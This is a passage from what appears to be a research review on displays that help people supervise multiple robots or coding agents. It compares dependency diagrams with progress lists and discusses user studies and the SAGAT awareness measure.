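The table of travel times is an example. If its entries are estimates of how long each agent would take to do each task, the same calculation finds the best assignment. That assignment may still not give an agent the task it could finish fastest, for the same reason as with robot 1. StarVis is also relevant because it showed times, priorities and conflicts rather than places. Kaminka and Elmaliach suggested, but did not test, using their dots to show how much work each robot has, with heavier loads higher up.

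A display of software agents can show how their tasks are linked instead of how far apart they are. Suppose agent 1 is changing how a program stores customers' addresses, agent 2 is writing invoices that use those addresses, and agent 3 is testing the invoices. A diagram with an arrow from each task to the next would show that agent 1 is holding up the other two. In a list of progress messages, agents 2 and 3 might just look slow. Larkin and Simon described this advantage of diagrams, which put related information in one place.

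Other advantages of maps carry over less well to task diagrams. A supervisor can learn where things are in a building because its layout stays the same, but the layout of a task diagram is arbitrary and may change whenever someone adds a task. Two tasks may be side by side only because there was room for them, while two agents editing the same file may appear far apart. The display would need to mark that conflict explicitly.

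There is little direct evidence about displays for software agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports a user study of a planning view and a live dashboard for people who run several coding agents at once. Its measures include work finished per minute and the number of agents running at the same time. Participants also rated how well they understood the dependencies between tasks and whether they noticed when agents needed them, but these self-ratings may not match what they actually understood or noticed.

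SAGAT would test awareness better, with questions such as which agent is waiting for which. If one group had a diagram and another had a list with the same information, comparing their answers would show whether arranging tasks spatially helps when the layout doesn't represent a physical space.
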